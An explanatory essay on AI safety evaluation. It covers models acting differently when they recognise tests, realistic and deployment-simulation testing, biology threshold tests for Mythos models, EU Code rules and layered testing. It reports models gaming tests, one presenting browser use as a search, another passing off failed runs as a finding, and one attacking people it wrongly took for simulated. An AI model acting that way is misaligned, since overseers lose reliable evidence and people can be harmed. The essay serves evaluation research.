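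Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially. A wrong description of the purpose had the opposite effect from a correct one. The gaps between tests and real use were largest in models that often guessed the purpose wrongly.

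These models may have behaved this way because they were trying to do what they thought the test rewarded. An agent that thinks it is being tested for persistence may continue despite a warning that it would obey when working for a customer. In a more serious case, AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 attacked real people after wrongly concluding that they were simulated. When a model recognises a test, the results can therefore overstate or understate the danger, so testers can't correct for this by always adjusting scores in the same direction.

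In its system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tries to measure more directly whether recognising a test affects the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that investigators used tools that examine the model's internal workings, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

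The critic mainly objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. The objection is fair, because a reader who knows only the 43% figure can't tell whether the model behaved better or worse in those transcripts, or by how much.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Declining makes sense if the model behaved well, since it may have done so only because it thought it was being tested. If the model behaved badly, the evaluator should still report the behaviour, for the reason Järviniemi and colleagues gave after the July incident.

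A model's awareness that it is being tested affects agent tests of conduct most, because these tests put the model in invented situations and draw conclusions from what it chooses to do. Fixed questions are often easier to recognise as tests, but a model answering a chemistry quiz may have no reason to change its answer. Red teamers' requests can also look like tests, though a real attacker's requests might look much the same. Test awareness probably affects uplift studies least, because the participants are real people who need help.

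### More realistic tests

Testers can make simulations more convincing. Souly and colleagues rebuilt much of the software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, including its tools and the way it manages long conversations. They then repeated ordinary coding tasks in the simulation and asked models to distinguish the results from records of real work. The best model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

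The same software worked less well for the sabotage scenarios, which models could still tell from real use, often because the situation was unusually sensitive. Better software can't fix that, since a request to change an AI model's values is suspicious in itself. The researchers argue that this matters less if the same requests also occur in real use, because the model would be suspicious there too. That is true of tasks people already give to models, but many of the most serious scenarios have not yet come up in real use.

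Testers also need to know how often a model mentions tests when nobody is testing it. *Beam Model Technical Report* compares how often Beam said it was being tested in safety tests and in real conversations. The rates were similar except in jailbreak tests, where Beam sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak. A model could reasonably do the same with a real attacker, so a high rate in jailbreak tests does not necessarily mean the tests are unrealistic.

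### Data from real use

Testers can start from real situations instead of inventing them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write a replacement. Graders then count how often the new replies contain each kind of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI repeats the count on real traffic to check the prediction.

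GPT-5.2 could barely distinguish the new replies from real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of the simulated ones and almost 100% of traditional tests. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might produce an estimate of 15 or about 7.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared simulated deployment with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of prohibited content changed by at least half. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in seven.

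The simulation's advantage was less clear against a much simpler forecast that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but was not better overall. It also badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model used a web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real tools, which engineers may be able to fix.

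When testing agents, OpenAI uses another language model to simulate their tools, because rerunning old commands on live systems could cause damage. At first, a model asked to tell simulated sessions from real ones mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulating model the original files and records of earlier tool responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

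Real conversations provide little evidence about rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Past conversations also come from people using an older model, so they may not include the requests that a more capable one would attract. Testing on them estimates what a model tends to do for ordinary users but gives little evidence of its maximum ability, so stronger elicitation is more useful than realistic conversations when testing for dangerous capabilities.

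Outside evaluators usually can't see private conversations. OpenAI tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the method used recent private data. With public data, the method is accurate enough to catch a large increase in misbehaviour, but not to confirm a company's exact figures.

### Measuring or removing the effect

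Testers can run the same scenario with and without a clue that it is a test, and report both results. This takes few resources and needs no access to the model's internals. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that the clue should include the test's purpose as well as the fact that it is a test. A small difference between the two results is less reassuring if the model recognised the scenario as a test even without the clue.

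Researchers with access to a model's internals can instead suppress the signals linked to test recognition and see how its behaviour changes. *EvalDetectBench* cites several studies in which doing so changed safety-relevant behaviour. This method avoids the difficulty of building a perfectly realistic scenario, but it may also disturb other parts of the model, so some of the new behaviour could be a side effect.

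Developers can also train models to behave consistently whether or not they suspect a test. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should behave this way and may mention its suspicions. If this training worked, test results would stay reliable even as models got better at recognising tests. Fable 5.2's drop from 34% to 7% suggests that the training has not fully worked yet.

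## How formats are combined before a release, and where they disagree

Developers usually weigh results from several formats before deciding on a release, and usually publish their reasoning in a system card alongside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers the biology tests in enough detail to follow the reasoning from scores to decision. The two names refer to the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has extra filters on biology and hacking, while Mythos has looser filters and is available only to vetted users.

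### The biology tests for Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's safety policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new one.

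Anthropic had treated earlier models as if they had reached CB-1, and it treated Mythos 5.1 the same way without claiming to be certain that it had. The protections for that level were therefore in place, and another high score on a CB-1 test would have changed very little, but it was still an open question whether the model had reached CB-2.

| Format | Task | Who built or ran it | Level Anthropic calls notable | Result |
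|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark | Virology questions with images | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Agent evaluation | Two long virology tasks | Anthropic with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Automated design test | DNA orders that evade suppliers' screening | SecureBio | All criteria met for ten of ten pathogens | One of ten |
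| Agent evaluation | RNA prediction and design | Dyno Therapeutics | Average above the 75th percentile of 57 people | Passed |
| Agent evaluation | Predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | Dyno Therapeutics | Better than a standard protein model | Passed |
| Red teaming | Catastrophic scenarios | Chemical and biological specialists | None given | Median uplift of 2 out of 4 in biology |
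| Red teaming | Design of a new agent | Anthropic's STEM Fellows | None given | Plans only marginally feasible |
| Team exercise | Protecting a crop from an engineered disease | Frontier Design Group | None given | Generalists nearly matched specialists |

Mythos 5.1 reached the notable level on four of the five automated tests. The RNA task is probably the most convincing, because its data are unpublished and the model can't have memorised them. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a numerical score, but isn't told what the scores measure. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and propose new ones that would score higher. On prediction, its average result beat the 90th percentile of the human participants, who came from the top of the US job market in this field. One of its eight attempts beat the best participant.

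The virology benchmark is much less useful for comparing models. Anthropic had recently updated the software that runs it, and that change alone lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 0.59 to 0.55 and raised Mythos 5's from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic plans to retire the DNA screening test because its grader may reject approaches that would work and accept some that wouldn't.

### The evidence that carried the decision

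Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. It describes its automated tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for such a decision, and its reasons come mostly from people who worked with the model. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the decision, also found that it rested mostly on expert and non-expert red teaming.

The experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's), and none of them gave it a 4. They found that it rarely had new ideas and kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. Its plans were too optimistic until someone challenged them. It made some scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and some of its figures for yields and doses turned out to be guesses. These faults bear directly on CB-2 because the model is supposed to replace the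 specialist, who is the person most likely to catch them.

The ratings are noisy. Two chemistry experts judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. A panel this small can describe faults well, but replacing one member could easily change its median rating.

The team exercise is also harder to reconcile with the decision than the red teaming is. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included plant disease specialists. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. This is close to a direct test of whether a model can stand in for scarce expertise, and the results suggest that it nearly can, at least in planning. But five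 teams are too few to settle the question, and the specialists noticed technical problems that the model missed.

Most participants in the human-run tests used an earlier version of the model without refusal training. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model but suspects they were somewhat more pronounced in the earlier version, and it says the difference modestly lowers its confidence. The difference matters more than Anthropic suggests, because the weaknesses were the main reason for the decision.

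Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods, but its biology results for Mythos 5.1 include no comparison with a control group. Seven of the nine participants in the crop exercise said they couldn't have completed it without the model, but their opinion is a weak substitute for a trial. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, Anthropic listed two biology uplift trials.

### Decisions that lean on earlier decisions

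Anthropic's judgements about new models depend on its judgements about earlier ones. In June, Anthropic called its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than those on previous models. It then cleared Mythos 5.1 partly because the new model had not significantly improved on the weaknesses of Mythos 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its disqualifying weaknesses. Each comparison is reasonable, but if the June decision was wrong, the later ones probably repeat the mistake.

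Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, again without declaring the CB-2 threshold crossed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from two new 16-hour team exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If 16 hours is two working days, the estimated speed-up rose from about fourfold to more than sevenfold. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

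Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic doesn't say what score would have changed it, and doubts that this method will detect a sudden jump in advance. The objection is a good one, because the classification stayed the same even though the estimated time saved nearly doubled, so an outsider can't tell whether any plausible result would have changed it. Anthropic could state beforehand which combination of results would change the classification, for example a rating of 4 from two experts together with a feasible plan from a generalist team. Fixed limits on single tests wouldn't solve the problem, since Mythos 5.1 passed most of the levels Anthropic had set for its automated tests.

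### The usual order and its costs

Developers generally begin with automated tests, which they can repeat on many versions of a model during training. Agent tests take longer to run and check. Red teaming needs specialists, so developers tend to do it once a nearly final version exists. Controlled trials with people are the rarest. Anthropic may omit them for models that are no more capable than the best existing ones, because it considers the results unlikely to change its assessment.

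These tests take very different amounts of effort. In the RNA test, Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts, each with up to two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) prices the newer model at $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the whole test would cost at most about $320, plus computing time, if the limit covers every token charged. The virus-shell test involved 40 attempts of up to 24 hours each, and its tokens would cost at most about $3,200. The crop exercise took 80 hours of biologists' time, not counting the time of the language model specialists and graders. In the Cambridge laboratory trial, 153 people could each attend 156 hours of sessions, or nearly 24,000 hours in all.

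Tests that are cheap to run can still take a lot of money or time to prepare. The WMDP question set cost over $200,000 to write, and Dyno Therapeutics has been collecting human results on its RNA task since 2018.

Testing in this order saves money only if some models score too low on the early tests to need the later ones. Suppose, for illustration, that an automated test costs $1,000 and a trial costs $500,000. If one model in five scores high enough to need the trial, the average cost per model is $101,000. If every model needs the trial, the automated test saves nothing. Frontier models are now close to that situation in biology, because they score high on most of the early tests.

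An early test can also miss a dangerous model. If it flags 90% of dangerous models, and a trial then identifies 90% of those flagged, the two together catch only 81%. Developers should therefore set a low threshold for further testing and accept some unnecessary trials.

Outside testers have similar problems with time and task difficulty. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave testers ten business days of access, and METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. These assessments cover AI research ability, not biology, but they show that an outside assessment may include little outside testing.

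The timing of a test affects which version of a model the results apply to. METR's (2026) observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and concern an early version. Testing early gives a developer time to act on a bad result, but someone then has to check whether later training changed anything important.

Human trials are the hardest evaluations to fit into this schedule. Anthropic released Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within five months, and the Cambridge team took longer than that to publish after its last session. A company could run a small trial of each model or a large trial of one model in several. The large trial is probably more useful, because a small one can rarely detect even a doubling of the success rate.

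### What the EU Code requires

Appendix 3 of the EU's Code of Practice sets quality standards for a company's full evaluations of systemic risks, the large-scale risks that the AI Act associates with the most capable models.

Evaluations need internal and external validity, and others must be able to reproduce their results using the same data, code and conditions. Good practice includes using enough runs or participants to detect an effect, and keeping test questions out of the training data.

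Companies' elicitation must be at least state of the art. It should match what a realistic attacker could get out of the model, including through better scaffolds or fine-tuning where those apply, and reduce the chance that the model deceives its testers. Anthropic's use of a version without refusal training serves the first aim, but that version has weaker scientific judgement, which creates a new obstacle to elicitation.

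The appendix also suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, including the time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten days. That is short by comparison but not a breach, because the figure covers only access to the model, and METR's work was only part of the evidence on one risk.

Companies must use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. The main exceptions are when a company can show that its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or that it searched early for suitable evaluators and couldn't find any. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Mythos 5.1 in-house, but outsiders built several of the biology tasks, graded the RNA work and organised the crop exercise. Their involvement provided a check on the scores, though Anthropic still made the final judgement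 about CB-2.

The Code is voluntary, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027. Fines are for breaking the Act, so a company that departs from Appendix 3 can still argue that it met its legal duties another way. How strictly the Commission reads words such as "adequate" will probably matter more than the list of requirements.

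### A tie on benchmarks and a gap in real work

The biology tests measured different abilities, so some disagreement between them is natural. Epoch AI's comparison is cleaner because it ranked the same models by both benchmarks and hand-graded work. The study measured capability but did not test safety.

The October round had 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The score is the share of Epoch's rubric for staff that the work meets, so 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. On Epoch's benchmark index, however, GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with Opus 5.5, ahead of Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

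In November, Hong reported that the next versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tied on the index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the real work and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In both rounds, Anthropic's model did better against OpenAI's on the real work, which people graded, than on the index.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Suppose the November round also had about 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The margin of error on the average would be

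2.23 × 25 / √11 ≈ 17 points

which is as large as the gap itself. The multiplier is 2.23 instead of the usual 1.96 because there are so few tasks. If the differences were more consistent, the evidence for a real lead would be stronger.

Hand grading can catch errors that an automatic check might miss. In an October example from Hong and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra designed a small experiment on other models and set their token limits too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models. A researcher could see that this conclusion was wrong, whereas an automatic check might have confirmed only that the experiment ran and the report was complete.

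Evaluations that use real tasks can also disagree. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks written with specialist firms, in fields from chip design to finance, though they considered it poor at software engineering. Epoch's tasks represent work at one research group. Both results may be accurate for the work they cover, but neither supports a general claim that one model is better "in practice".

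Two models with the same score on a biology benchmark could differ a good deal in how much they help with a long project. The red teamers who tested Mythos 5.1 reported that it did defined tasks competently but made errors of judgement that only a knowledgeable reader would catch. Epoch's staff reported much the same kind of fault.

### The evaluation gap and the case for layers

Performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the real world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this wider problem the "evaluation gap".

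A benchmark alone can overstate a model's ability. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the experts' average on virology questions, but biologists found it well short of a leading expert. Tests can also understate a danger when the testers use a weak scaffold or the model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested.

Developers respond by combining formats, on the theory that each will catch problems the others miss. The Mythos 5.1 tests support this up to a point. Automated tests gave Anthropic scores it could compare across models, which red teaming could not have provided, while red teamers found errors of judgement that no score had revealed.

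The arithmetic behind layering is attractive. Suppose each of three formats has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If they miss for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But suppose that half of each format's 20% comes from one shared flaw, which makes all three fail together 10% of the time. In the remaining 90% of cases, each format misses separately with a probability of about 11%, and the chance that all three miss is

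0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³ ≈ 10%

This is more than twelve times as high. Adding more formats with the same flaw to the first three would never bring it below 10%.

Shared flaws are easy to find. Anthropic used the earlier version without refusal training for its red teaming and for several automated CB-1 scores, so any flaw in that version could have lowered several results at once. Using the same grader for several evaluations can also give them a shared flaw. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a faked 3D image that a judge could detect only by opening the project and inspecting its geometry. An AI judge that can't operate the software well will miss the fake for the same reason the AI worker couldn't do the job properly. If such a judge graded a benchmark, an agent test and an automated red-team exercise, three good results would be much weaker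 evidence than they seem.

Evaluations can also share flaws when they rely on the same people or organisations. The same experts may write the questions, act as red teamers and advise on the threshold. A company that chooses the tests, supplies the model and edits the summary can unintentionally influence every layer of evaluation. METR drafted its own summaries of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 and signed off on the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit them.

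Developers should count sources of error as well as tests in their release documents, though this is no reason to use fewer formats. A company that has already run three automated biology tests on one version of a model would probably learn more from a single test with a different version, grader and team than from a fourth automated test. It could also plant a known weakness, for instance by training a copy of the model to hide an ability, and check which layers of testing detect it. If none do, they share a flaw.
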